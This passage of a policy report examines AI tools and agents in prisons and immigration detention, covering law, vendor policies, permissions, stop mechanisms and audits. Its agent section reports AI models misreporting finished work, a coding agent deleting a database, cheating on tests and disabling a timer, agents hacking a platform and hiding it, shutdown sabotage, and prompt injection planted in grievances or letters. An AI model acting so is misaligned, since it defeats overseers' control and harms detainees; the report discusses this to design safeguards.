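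In the United States, M-25-21, a White House memo on federal agencies' use of AI, could apply to PATTERN, the risk assessment tool whose categories largely determine how fast federal prisoners earn time credits. The memo would require testing and, where appropriate, a way to appeal. It wouldn't forbid the fixed link between risk category and credits, which Congress wrote into law.

### Security exemptions, simple formulas and contractors

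The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for national security. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a system also used for law enforcement has to comply, so a prison can't exempt its call monitoring just by sharing some flagged calls with an intelligence service. M-25-21 excludes "national security systems", a legal term that mainly covers intelligence, military command and weapons. ICE's detention software shouldn't qualify, even if officials describe immigration as a security threat.

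A less obvious gap is that some simple formulas may not count as AI. M-25-21 treats no system as too simple to qualify, but it excludes software that only follows rules written by people. PATTERN's weights came from data, so it should be covered. ICE's Risk Classification Assessment may not be, if officials chose its points by hand. Yet hand-picked points are more likely to be wrong than tested ones, and a wrong score does the same harm to a person in detention whether or not the software counts as AI. A law that covered any score used in a custody decision would avoid the problem.

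Several AI rules cover contractors as well as the authorities that hire them. The AI Act's crime-prediction ban can apply to companies acting for the authorities, M-25-21 extends to AI used on an agency's behalf, and the Council of Europe wants governments to hold vendors to its principles. Some privacy laws, however, exempt contractors. Illinois has one of America's strictest biometric laws, which requires a company to get written consent before it collects a voiceprint and lets people sue if it doesn't. But the law exempts contractors working for state or local government, so a phone company working for a county jail could collect voiceprints without asking.

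## What an AI agent in custody should be allowed to do

Most of these laws are written for software that advises an official, who then acts. An AI agent could close a grievance, cancel a medical appointment or order a cell search before any official looked at the case. Agents with such powers have mostly only been proposed for custody so far, so the evidence on how they fail comes from offices, software companies and laboratories.

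### What changes when software acts

An officer can delete the words "grievance resolved" if a language model drafts them by mistake. But if an agent closes the grievance, the complaint drops off the list that staff work through, and the prisoner's time to appeal may start and run out before he finds out.

An agent also takes many steps in a row. If handling a grievance takes ten steps, and each independently goes right 99% of the time, about 96 of every 1,000 grievances would involve at least one wrong step (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%). An officer who reads only the final reply wouldn't notice if the agent had opened another man's file at step two.

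### Invented facts and copied errors

Agents sometimes report work that they haven't done. OpenAI found in August 2025 that about 2% of its GPT-5 reasoning model's answers, in a sample resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, were deceptive, for instance by claiming a task was finished when it wasn't. The rate for an older model, o3, was about 5%. Newer models may do better, but an agent in a prison could still say "I have told the nurse" when it hasn't. An operator can prevent this error by showing that statement only after the messaging system has confirmed delivery.

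In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

Errors already in a file are dangerous too, because language models tend to repeat them and add to them. Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a blood test that doesn't exist. Depending on the model, 50% to 82% of the answers repeated the detail or elaborated on it. A warning in the instructions cut the average from 66% to 44%. An agent that read the false note about Luis's relapse might book him a drug test, and the booking would be one more record that seemed to confirm the relapse.

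In Corrections1's *AI behind the walls*, Eliasar Herrera, who oversees contracts for the federal prison system but was giving his own views, argues that AI shouldn't fill gaps in a shift log or change the meaning of an officer's notes. If an officer notes that a resident "says he was late because of work", for example, AI shouldn't turn this into an admission of breaking the schedule. A sensible extension would be to require the agent to cite a source, other than its own earlier entries, for every statement it adds to a record.

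### Instructions hidden in a letter

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text, so it can follow a sentence in a document as if it were an instruction. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection. A prisoner could write in a grievance that the system must mark all complaints against an officer as resolved. Someone with a grudge could add a line to a letter that makes the agent request a search of a prisoner's cell.

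Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks with AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Attacks planted in emails and other files succeeded against the best agents in under a quarter of cases, and in 8% when a second program screened for them. In a public contest run by Andy Zou and colleagues (2025), people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts worked, or about 3%, but a prisoner with a tablet can keep trying. If each attempt had a 1% chance of working, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

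A stronger defence limits what the agent can do after it reads untrusted text. Debenedetti et al. (2025) built a system called CaMeL that fixes its plan before reading such text, so the text can't add new steps. CaMeL completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. In a prison, the component that reads letters would not be able to order a search or close anyone else's complaint. This doesn't protect against ordinary lies, so if a letter falsely claims that a man has a knife, an officer still has to decide whether to believe it.

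### Meeting the target and missing the purpose

An operator that buys an agent to clear a backlog of grievances will probably measure how fast the agent closes them. The agent could score well by marking complaints as duplicates, or by asking a Vietnamese speaker a question in English and closing the case when they don't answer. People under pressure do these things too, but a colleague may object.

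METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in 2025 that o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research engineering tasks. In one attempt to speed up a program, it took the answer the scoring software had already computed, and it disabled the timer. In a simulated company built by Frank Xu and colleagues (2024), an agent couldn't find the colleague it needed to consult, so it gave another user that colleague's name.

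Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but only 9% when it could stop and refer the problem to a person. An agent that handles grievances should therefore always be able to hand a case to staff, and the operator shouldn't penalize it for doing so.

In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, and sometimes tried to hide what they had done. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it "a warning shot", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). A grievance agent would have far less power, but the hack is a good reason to keep the log of an agent's actions where the agent can't change it.

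### What AI developers allow

AI companies set conditions on the use of their models, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is particularly strict about custody. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The policy prohibits customers from using the company's models to make or suggest decisions in policing and criminal justice, such as whether to detain someone or grant early release. It also prohibits tracking people through their communications, location or associations without their consent, and inferring emotions except for medical or safety reasons.

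On a plain reading, Anthropic's usage policy bars vendors from using its models to recommend parole or scan prison calls for threats. A vendor might reply that callers consent by staying on the line after the recorded notice. The policy treats paperwork differently. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* says that an older version had confusing exceptions for back-office tools and analysis, and that new wording clarified the rules without changing what they allowed.

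Immigration custody is harder to classify. Anthropic's policy allows its models to recommend a person's immigration status if a qualified reviewer checks the recommendation and the person knows that AI was involved. But a recommendation to detain the same person would probably count as law enforcement, which the policy prohibits even with review.

OpenAI leaves more to its own discretion. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, require customers to get the company's approval for any law enforcement use and forbid them from automating "high-stakes actions" in law enforcement, migration or medicine without human review. The 2025 version restricted automated "decisions". The new wording also covers transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights or safety. This suits agents better, because an agent can harm a detainee by cancelling his appointment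 without deciding anything about him.

OpenAI's principles for national security and law enforcement work rule out automated findings that a person meets the legal standard for detention. They also rule out mass domestic surveillance, described as "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring. A prison that scans every call under a statute and a written policy could argue that its monitoring is authorized and constrained.

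Anthropic and OpenAI can both relax their rules for governments. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI grants exceptions case by case. OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War lists high-stakes automated decisions as a red line, but it permits "all lawful purposes", subject to safety and oversight protocols. The same phrase in a prison contract would give prisoners very little protection, because American law allows most of the scanning and scoring that prisons do.

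The limits seem to have some effect. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE have felt stifled by Anthropic's policy. But an agency that dislikes one company's terms can look for another supplier, or run a freely downloadable model on its own computers. Detainees can't enforce any of these policies. They may not know which one applies, because Anthropic lets customers disclose that they use AI without naming the model.

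Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct* requires customers to put strong technical controls on what their applications decide and do, including applications that act autonomously. In September 2026, Microsoft also published a draft code for the models it builds itself. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that these models may not resist correction or shutdown, expand the goals that operators set, or let a web page change their core rules. Any agent to which they delegate work must meet at least the same safety limits and honour shutdown instructions.

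BNN Bloomberg reports that the draft also counts any breach of the code as a failure. This helps with the problem of targets, because an agent that deceived a detainee to close his grievance would have failed. Microsoft asked for public comments over six weeks and plans to use a revised code to guide its models from 2027, though it is still unclear how well they will follow it. One question Microsoft left open is how AI should treat someone in a sensitive state, as many people are on their first night in jail.

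### Which steps need a person

These policies leave most everyday steps in a prison undecided. One way to sort them is to compare the harm from waiting for approval with the harm from acting wrongly. Let p be the chance that a step is warranted, D the harm from delaying a warranted step, and F the harm from taking an unwarranted one. If the person who would approve the step always judges correctly, acting without approval is better on average when

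pD > (1 − p)F, which means p > F/(F + D)

If a wasted visit by a nurse does 1 unit of harm and a late response to a heart attack does 100, the agent should raise the alarm whenever the chance of an emergency is above about 1%. If wrongly moving someone to isolation does 50 units of harm and a short wait for an officer does 5, the agent should order the move only when it is more than about 91% sure that the move is needed. An agent that has only read a transcript will rarely have grounds to be that sure. These numbers are invented, but most reasonable alternatives would also put the two thresholds far apart.

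In the next table, limits marked "inference" follow from the failures or from this comparison rather than from a developer's policy or a practitioner's advice.

| Step | Permission | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a medical alarm | Alone | Inference: delay can kill |
| Log a complaint and confirm receipt | Alone | Inference: easy to correct |
| Hand a case to staff | Alone | Inference from the cheating tests |
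| Give advice about symptoms | Named clinician approves | Anthropic requires qualified review |
| Close or reject a grievance | Named official approves | Inference from misused targets |
| Change an existing record | Named official approves | Inference from copied errors |
| Carry out any adverse action | Named official decides first | OpenAI requires human review; naming the official is an inference |
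| Decide discipline, security level or use of force | Never | Corrections1 |
| Decide on detention or release | Never | Anthropic, which also bans suggestions |
| Read privileged communications | Never | Inference from the law on privilege |
| Expand its own goals | Never | Microsoft's draft, as reported by Gibson |
| Change its own permissions or log | Never | Inference from the Hugging Face hack |

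The medical alarm needs careful design because Anthropic also requires a qualified person to review AI recommendations about triage, except where fixed rules leave the model no judgement to make about the individual. Clinicians could therefore list complaints that always trigger an alarm, such as chest pain or trouble breathing. Recognising chest pain in a badly spelled message still takes some judgement, so the operator should ask Anthropic whether the exemption applies.

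An agent should have access only to the data its task requires. A grievance agent needs the complaint, the person's location and their language, but not their calls or their immigration file. If it can't open those records, a hidden instruction can't make it reveal them.

Anthropic requires chatbots that deal with the public to disclose at the start of a session that they are AI. Someone in custody also needs to know who can read the conversation, since he may assume a polite exchange is confidential. When the agent is unsure what he means, it should show staff his original words and the possible meanings, because a confidence score alone, such as "82% confident", would be of little use to an officer.

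Before an agent changes a record, the system should save the old version and note which other records and messages depend on that record. Holding routine messages for an hour would give staff time to cancel a wrong one. Some actions still can't be undone in practice. If the agent wrongly tells a detainee that his deadline has passed, he may abandon his case, and ICE may deport him before a correction reaches him the next week.

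### A complaint of chest pain

Suppose Tomás, an immigration detainee from Guatemala, types a grievance at 2 a.m. in Mam, a Mayan language, and the software translates it as "chest pain, nurse refused me". ICE's 2026 standards let AI review and answer "basic" grievances. This one isn't basic, but a tired reader might classify it as a complaint about a rude nurse.

The agent reads the message, his name, his bed number and his language setting. It leaves his medical file to the nurse. It also doesn't open his past grievances, because a record of frequent complaints might make this one look less credible. "Chest pain" is on the clinicians' list, so the agent sends the alarm before doing anything else.

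The alarm goes to the medical unit and to the officer in charge of the shift, because the man may be complaining about the nurse on duty. It contains his location, his original words and the translation, marked as unchecked. "Refused me" could mean that the nurse wouldn't see him or wouldn't give him medicine, and the agent shouldn't choose between the two. The agent also requests a telephone interpreter. If nobody acknowledges the alarm within two minutes, the system rings the control room, where an officer can send someone to his bed and call an ambulance.

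Once the messaging system confirms delivery, Tomás receives a reply that a professional translator prepared in advance: "This is a computer program, not a person. It has alerted the medical staff and the officer in charge. If you feel worse, call an officer now." He can also play it as audio, since many Mam speakers don't read the language. The agent doesn't ask about his symptoms, because it might cancel the alarm based on his answers, and he could die if one were mistranslated.

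The log records his message, the translation, each alert, and who responded and when. The grievance stays open after the nurse has seen him, because a named official who doesn't supervise that nurse still has to explain why someone turned him away earlier.

The agent must not tell Tomás that the pain is probably indigestion, record the nurse's version as fact, or send the complaint to the officer handling his deportation. If the software doesn't support Mam at all, it should raise an alarm that a detainee has sent a message nobody can read.

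Staff could probably handle the extra alarms. If 50 of a facility's 1,000 monthly grievances triggered an alarm and each alarm led to a ten-minute visit, the visits would take about eight hours a month. Even if only five of the 50 were emergencies, precision would be 10%, well above the 1% threshold.

### Stopping an agent

A stop mechanism shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models maths problems and warned them that their computer was about to shut down. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown despite being instructed to allow it. The setting was artificial, and newer models may behave differently. A prison can avoid the problem by cutting off the agent's access to the records and messaging systems, and any shift supervisor should be able to do this without ringing the vendor.

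Cutting off an agent's access doesn't stop steps already under way. Staff also need to cancel messages waiting to go out, halt any other agents working on its behalf and see a list of what it has changed. Someone must take over the medical alarms immediately, or shutting the agent off could lead to a death.

Anthropic requires equipment such as locks to stop or remain in a "safe state" when a person intervenes or the connection fails. A safe state is hard to define for a cell door, since a locked door is dangerous in a fire and an open one is dangerous in a riot. Operators would do better not to let agents control cell doors.

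The law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2026) argues in *The Immigration Enforcement Hydra Without a Kill Switch* that American immigration enforcement has no mechanism for stopping its automated systems. After the Hugging Face hack, two members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the secretary of homeland security shut down certain large private AI models in an emergency. The same secretary oversees ICE and is therefore responsible for the government's own automated enforcement.

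Sharma gives a fuller account in the podcast *The Dangers of Privatized, Automated Immigration Enforcement* (McBrien, Sharma and Patja, 2026), where she describes a network of vendors' systems that exchange data, with Palantir's software at the centre. Because the systems work together, the network is more resilient than any one product, and so harder to stop. Most of her examples concern finding and arresting people, and officers still make the arrests, so the examples don't show that an agent has run out of control in detention.

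If a grievance agent sent a false report to ICE's case system, the report would remain there even after staff switched off the agent. Staff could remove it only if each receiving system recorded which entries came from the agent and let staff withdraw those entries together.

### Approvals that nobody reads

A named person's approval may become a formality. OpenAI concedes that reviewers may defer to a system, lack time to assess its output or be unable to intervene, and wants human judgement to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". In McBrien and colleagues' podcast, Sharma cites reports of people who showed ICE agents a birth certificate and were told the agents had to trust Mobile Fortify, an app meant to check immigration status.

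Studies differ on how readily judges and parole officials follow a score, but workload alone can make careful approval impossible. If an agent proposes 400 steps in an eight-hour shift, an officer who does nothing else has 72 seconds for each. A cap of 40 would allow 12 minutes each. The officer should see the evidence before the agent's proposal, and should write the reason for an adverse action in their own words. This would use up much of the time the agent saves. If the operator can't spare that time, the agent shouldn't propose adverse actions.

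### When an alarm leads to isolation

As with flagged calls about suicide, a well-meant alarm can do harm if staff respond with isolation. Suppose a woman writes that she "can't go on", meaning that she can't go on sharing a cell with someone who snores, and staff isolate her after an agent alerts them to the message. If the harm of that false alarm were 50 units instead of 1, the threshold for the agent to raise the alarm on its own would rise from about 1% to 33%.

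The operator has to limit what staff may do in response to the alarm, because the agent can't solve this problem by writing a gentler message. For example, the operator could allow isolation only after a clinician has spoken to the woman and found no safer way to protect her. An operator that won't accept such a rule shouldn't let an agent send this kind of alarm.

### Whether to use agents at all

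The best argument against any deployment is that detained people lack the usual protections against bad software. They can't choose another provider and rarely have lawyers, and the operator that benefits from closing grievances quickly also handles complaints about those closures. A small trial may be hard to end. Sharma points out that agencies build their work around a product until replacing it becomes too expensive, and then keep renewing the contract. An alarm system bought this year could have permission to close grievances in three years.

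She also argues that human judgement and public participation are a useful restraint on government power, and that systems bought through contracts avoid much of it. Contract terms don't go out for public comment. Defenders can reply that voters elected an administration that promised more enforcement, but people who voted for more deportations didn't necessarily vote for software to answer complaints of chest pain.

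Excluding agents, however, would still leave Tomás without a nurse who speaks Mam. Detainees already die after poor medical care, and a grievance written at 2 a.m. may sit unread until morning or much longer. An agent that could only raise alarms, log complaints and hand cases to staff would have few ways to make his situation worse, as long as the facility kept its interpreters and emergency buttons.

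An agent would also have to work better than simpler options. A button marked "medical emergency" in 30 languages and a program that sends every night-time grievance to a telephone interpreter both work without a language model. A detention agency could try the button in some housing units and the agent in others, and measure how long clinicians take to reach someone who is ill. If the times are similar, the agency should choose the button, because it can't produce a false reply or follow a hidden instruction.

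The case against agents that propose or carry out adverse actions is much stronger, and operators shouldn't use agents this way now. They would save officers some typing, but a mistake could take away months of someone's freedom, and the approval step meant to catch mistakes is the safeguard most likely to fail. Even the alarm is worth trying only where someone can respond to it, so a jail with no nurse at night should hire one first.

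## Audits, public inventories and outside inspection

When an operator promises that a nurse will answer every alarm and an officer will listen to every flagged call, someone else has to check that they do. An audit examines both the software and what staff do with its output. Custody needs audits more than most places do because a detained person may know that a flag is wrong and still be unable to get it corrected.

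### The steps of an audit

An audit of a call-monitoring tool or a grievance agent would go roughly in this order:

1. List every system in use, including features that came switched on with a phone contract.
2. Test each one before using it, on local calls or records for which people have already worked out the right answers.
3. Log every output and every decision by staff to follow or override it.
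4. Check random samples of the results, including cases the software ignored.
5. Start from known harm, such as a death or a wrongful stay in isolation, and find out whether software contributed.
6. Publish the error rates and what the operator did about them.
7. Suspend any tool that fails limits the operator set in advance.

The public reviews of PATTERN, the federal risk score, probably come closest to this, but the tool has stayed in use even though they keep finding racial gaps. Suspending it could also do harm, since prisoners' time credits depend on it. An operator therefore needs to decide what staff will use instead before a tool is suspended.

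### What a log should hold

Suppose an inspector looks into Marcus's isolation two years later. To reconstruct the decision, she would need:

- the recording, and the transcript as the software first wrote it;
- the version of the model, with its settings and any word list in force that day;
- the exact output, including any score or translation;
- who reviewed it, what they could see, and whether they played the audio;
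- the decision, the reason for it and any override;
- every other record or agency that received the output;
- the result of any later hearing or correction.

An inspector can't rely on running the call through the software again to reproduce the original output, because the vendor may have updated the model, and a language model can give different answers to the same input. Timestamps also help show whether an officer listened to the whole call. If he had a nine-minute call open for 40 seconds, he didn't listen to all of it.

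Records of staff overriding a tool's ratings can expose problems that a test of the software would miss. Canada's auditor general reported in 2022 that prison staff had raised the security level of about half of the Indigenous women whom a scoring tool had rated minimum-security, compared with about a quarter of the non-Indigenous women with the same rating.

Operators can also lose or destroy records. A death in January 2026 at Camp East Montana, an ICE detention site in Texas, was a homicide. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the site gave ICE no use-of-force or death report and that evidence "was missing or destroyed", according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. A logging system should therefore copy each entry immediately to a server that neither the operator nor the vendor controls.

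Keeping every record forever would create another surveillance archive. An operator could instead keep full records of adverse actions until all appeals are over, and only a small random sample of other records.

### Sampling what the software ignored

At a facility like Tomás's, where detainees file 12,000 grievances a year, the agent might raise 600 alarms, 60 of them for real emergencies, and mark the other 11,400 grievances non-urgent. An auditor who read all 600 alarms would learn that 10% were correct, but not how many emergencies the agent missed, because those would all be among the 11,400.

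So she draws 300 of the grievances marked non-urgent at random and asks clinicians to read them, and they find none that are urgent. If a share p of the grievances marked non-urgent were urgent, the chance of drawing 300 without finding one would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1%, that chance is about 5%, so she can say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 1%.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds. One per cent of 11,400 is about 110 people, so the agent could have caught 60 emergencies and missed 110. Larger samples narrow the range:

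| Grievances sampled, none urgent | Upper limit on the share that are urgent | Emergencies that could still be missed in a year | Reading time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 340 | 8 hours |
| 300 | 1% | about 110 | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 33 | 83 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 | 250 hours |

The auditor can find more misses for the same effort by sampling heavily from messages that are likely to be missed, such as those in Mam. She can also start from ambulance calls and check what each patient wrote in the days before. The clinicians need the original message or a human translation, because a bad machine translation may have caused the miss.

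Even a very large sample of complaints includes only those that people file. NPR found that ICE's grievance system was barely operational, and detainees who have given up on it won't appear in any such sample.

### California's inventory

A 2023 law requires California's technology department to report every year on the state's high-risk automated decision systems, which assist or replace human judgement in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. State agencies reported none in 2025 and six in 2026, according to Johnson's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

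The agencies had been using some of the six systems for years. According to Stocktonia (2026), the news organisation CalMatters had called the earlier report surprising because the corrections department had already disclosed using software to predict people's behaviour after release.

Three of the six systems belong to that department. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) describes them:

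| System | What it does | How to dispute the result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Scores needs, such as drug treatment, to choose programmes | Staff can override it |
| California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA) | Predicts felony arrest within three years of release to parole, from 1 to 5 | Appeal to the county that reported the criminal record |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Recommends a response to parole violations, and whether to end parole | Staff can override it, with reasons |

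These entries are useful because they show, for example, that a CSRA score of 5 bars someone from the state's community reentry programmes and brings stricter parole supervision. The department can't change an automated CSRA score itself, so a prisoner with a wrong conviction on his record needs to complain to someone other than his counsellor.

The inventory gives no error rates for the three systems, and some of the safeguards are weaker than they sound. The corrections department tests the parole violation tool by checking that each combination of scores and charges produces the intended response. This shows that the software follows its rules but doesn't test whether the rules are good. The department also describes the CSRA as a "second opinion" on COMPAS, but the CSRA predicts arrests and COMPAS identifies needs, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is accurate.

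Each agency decides for itself whether its systems are high-risk. The technology department questions agencies that report a high-risk system but describes no similar check on agencies that report none. County jails aren't state agencies, so the inventory leaves out tools like the one Riverside County wanted for its phone calls.

### Federal inventories

The US Justice Department listed 315 uses of AI for 2025, 31% more than the year before, and 188 of them are active, according to MeriTalk. Haddad notes that the uses extend to federal prisons. The department may be using more AI or just reporting more of it. Its *AI Inventory* for 2024 was 16 times as long as the one for 2023, an increase that surely came at least partly from fuller reporting.

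The Justice Department has said its 2025 list is incomplete because laws and policies restrict what it can share, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. Some entries give little detail. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found one FBI tool whose output the inventory described only as "text". If the prison system described its call-monitoring software that way, Marcus's sister could learn that the software existed but not whether it transcribed her words, flagged threats or did both.

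The Department of Homeland Security publishes more detail, but it exempts many tools from the strictest rules. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the department listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but "determined not" to be. The department usually explained that the tool only supports a human decision. Just Security had criticised similar reasoning in an earlier inventory because people tend to defer to automated outputs.

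The Department of Homeland Security's *Hurricane Score* rated how likely people under ICE supervision were to abscond. In the tool's inventory entry, the department answered "yes" to questions about testing, impact assessment and independent review, but it gave no results, and the reviewer was its own chief AI officer. For the question about appeals, it chose a stock answer saying that law, "operational limitations" or government guidance ruled them out, without specifying which. Tech Policy Press reports that, according to an earlier inventory, the department wouldn't disclose scores to the people rated or their lawyers.

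The White House's deadline for dropping non-compliant tools was 3 April 2026. The Department of Homeland Security didn't publish its updated safeguards until July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), so outsiders can't tell which tools complied in the meantime.

ICE no longer uses the Hurricane Score, which the July update lists as retired. FedScoop reports no official reason for retiring it. The score may have failed a test, or the switch to ankle monitors may have made it pointless. Old scores could still be in people's files.

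The same update shows that ICE began using a translation tool in immigration interviews in June 2025, though the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology praised the new entry for naming the vendor and the risks but objected that it came a year late.

A list of separate tools also leaves out the connections between them. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* that ICE has deployed 12 AI applications and is building a common data layer across its enforcement systems. Each entry should state which other systems receive the tool's output, so that people know where to send corrections.

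### Inspectors and ombudsmen

Inspectors can compare an inventory with what happens on a housing unit, but American immigration detention now has far fewer inspectors. Congress created the Office of the Immigration Detention Ombudsman in 2019 to handle complaints and inspect facilities. The office also reviewed every report of a death in custody. It had more than 100 employees at the start of 2025 and five a year later, according to NPR's *DHS blames funding lapse for shutdown of internal detention oversight*.

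The independent office that handled misconduct in immigration detention shut down in May 2026. The department blamed Congress for not funding it, but a lawyer whose organisation is suing said the law still requires the office to exist (Romero and Pecorin, 2026, *Independent agency overseeing misconduct in immigration detention facilities shut down*). The department's civil rights office was down to about 22 people, according to court filings collected by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

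ICE still inspects its own facilities, but less often. It published 36% fewer inspection reports in 2025 than in 2024, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *ICE Inspections Plummeted as Detentions Soared in 2025*. CBS News' *More than a dozen immigration detention facilities have gone over a year* reports that inspectors now visit every year or two instead of twice a year. In November 2026, GAO's *Immigration Detention* found that ICE was relying more on facilities to inspect themselves and had not used its data to assess how the changes affected conditions.

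The number of facilities with ICE's top rating, "superior", has tripled since 2024, CalMatters (2026) reports. Deaths in custody also rose. That doesn't prove that conditions got worse, since more deaths would be expected with more people in detention, but the ratings are hard to believe when ICE has weakened its standards and inspects less. A former inspector general warned that this kind of oversight masks unsafe conditions (Newhouse, 2026, *‘Life-and-death implications’*).

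The department's current inspector general can still make unannounced visits. Inspectors visited the Florida site known as "Alligator Alcatraz" in January 2026, but their report came out in September, after the site had closed, according to Human Rights Watch's *Oversight Reports Echo HRW Findings on US Immigration Abuses* (2026). A vendor could update an AI model several times in those eight months.

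England and Wales have stronger outside inspection. HM Inspectorate of Prisons is independent of the prison service and inspects prisons and immigration removal centres, usually without warning. It can't order changes, but if the chief inspector issues an "urgent notification" about a prison, the justice secretary must respond publicly within 28 days. A similar deadline would also be useful when a risk score is found to be faulty.

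The Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture took effect in 2006, and more than 90 countries have joined it. Each must have independent bodies that can visit places of detention, interview detainees in private and see information about their treatment, which should include risk scores and flags. A UN committee can also visit. The United States hasn't joined. Some members resist inspection, and the committee suspended a visit to Australia in 2022 after New South Wales and Queensland kept it out of some facilities.

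None of these bodies appears to test software routinely. They already know what people in custody complain about, and they could start by hiring a few specialists, which would cost much less than setting up a new inspectorate.

### Courts, journalists and researchers

Judges can order an agency to open its records. A federal court told ICE to let independent monitors inspect its detention centre in Adelanto, California, and see detainees' electronic records, but the government is appealing, according to Law360's *Feds Again Turn To 9th Circ. In Fight Over ICE Facility*. This access would let monitors check how long a nurse took to arrive after a detainee complained of chest pain. In Baltimore, a judge ordered ICE to hand over cell counts and medical data from its short-term holding rooms, as Law360 reports in *Judge Orders ICE Reports After Hold Room Violations*.

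Court orders also need enforcing. In its *Opinion Granting Permanent Injunction and Certifying Class* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found that ICE had violated earlier orders about its Manhattan holding rooms, for example by exceeding capacity limits and failing to provide confidential legal calls.

Journalists and researchers have no right to enter a prison, yet they have made many of the most important discoveries about these tools, including ProPublica's on COMPAS and David Hausman's on ICE's New York office. Public records laws help them investigate. According to Lawfare, records released under the Freedom of Information Act showed that the federal immigration service had expanded nationwide a tool for flagging asylum applications before anyone approved the required privacy assessment.

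### Audits that changed a system

The investigation of OxRec, the Dutch tool for predicting reoffending, led to an order to fix it or stop using it. The investigators had measured specific errors, and the justice ministry had the authority to demand a change.

In the clearest case of operators losing a contract over an audit, auditors found in 2013 that G4S and Serco had charged Britain's Ministry of Justice for tagging people who were dead or back in prison. The companies repaid more than £170 million and lost the tagging contracts. The ministry had a strong reason to act because it had been overcharged. Agencies have less reason to correct wrongful flags, which harm the detained person far more than the agency.

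A finding against a prison service can have little effect if nobody orders a change, as happened in Canada. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the prison service had broken the law by using risk tools without checking whether they were accurate for Indigenous prisoners. The court issued a declaration but didn't order the service to stop using the tools.

A system can also get worse after an audit. ICE's Risk Classification Assessment lost its ability to recommend release about two years after the inspector general criticised it. The audit may not have caused that change, but auditors should still specify what a repaired tool must do and check the tool again after the repair.

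### Cost, privacy and secrecy

Audits cost money that a short-staffed jail could spend on officers. But the sample of 300 grievances takes only 25 hours to read, and 1% of the federal prison system's $106 million call-monitoring contract would provide about $212,000 a year for five years. Small jails could share the cost of testing a product they all use, but each would still need to check a sample of its own results because accents, slang and staff habits differ.

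A better objection is that these audits invade privacy. To find missed threats, auditors have to listen to calls that the software did not flag, most of which are innocent conversations between prisoners and their families. Auditors should exclude privileged calls, keep the samples small and report only totals, unless they hear of an immediate danger to someone's life.

Security can be a reason to delay publishing some results. Publishing a high miss rate might encourage some people to plan crimes by phone, so an operator could first give that figure to an independent inspector, then publish it after fixing the problem. Auditors can test a tool without seeing its code, so vendors can keep the code secret.

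The most serious risk is that an audit makes a bad tool look respectable. A good rating can mean little, as ICE's "superior" ratings show. A hearing officer might trust a flag because an outside firm has "audited" the software, even if the firm found that only 4% of flags were correct. The risk is greater if the vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

An operator can reduce this danger by announcing its limits before the audit starts. For example, it could announce that it will stop using flags in disciplinary cases if more than one in 20 of the resulting punishments prove wrong, but will still let officers use the flags to choose which calls to listen to.

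### Contract terms

When the British ministry proposed a deeper audit of its tagging contracts, Serco agreed but G4S at first refused, and the ministry asked the Serious Fraud Office to investigate. An agency should settle access before it signs. A contract for custody software should state that:

- the agency owns the logs and can export them in a usable form, including after the contract ends;
- independent auditors can test the tool with their own examples and publish the results;
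- the vendor must announce changes to the model and keep the old version available for testing;
- the vendor can't cite trade secrecy to keep the data behind an adverse action from a court or the person's lawyer;
- the same terms bind subcontractors, such as a cloud company that transcribes the calls;
- the agency can switch the tool off without penalty if it fails a stated limit.

Payment terms also matter, because a vendor paid per flag has a reason to produce more flags, and a vendor paid per closed grievance has a reason to close grievances quickly.

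The White House's memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, sets some terms for newer federal contracts. Vendors may not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent, and agencies should ask for notice before a vendor adds new AI features. The memorandum doesn't apply to state prisons or county jails. A single county has little bargaining power with a company like Securus, but a state could write these terms into a standard contract for all its jails.
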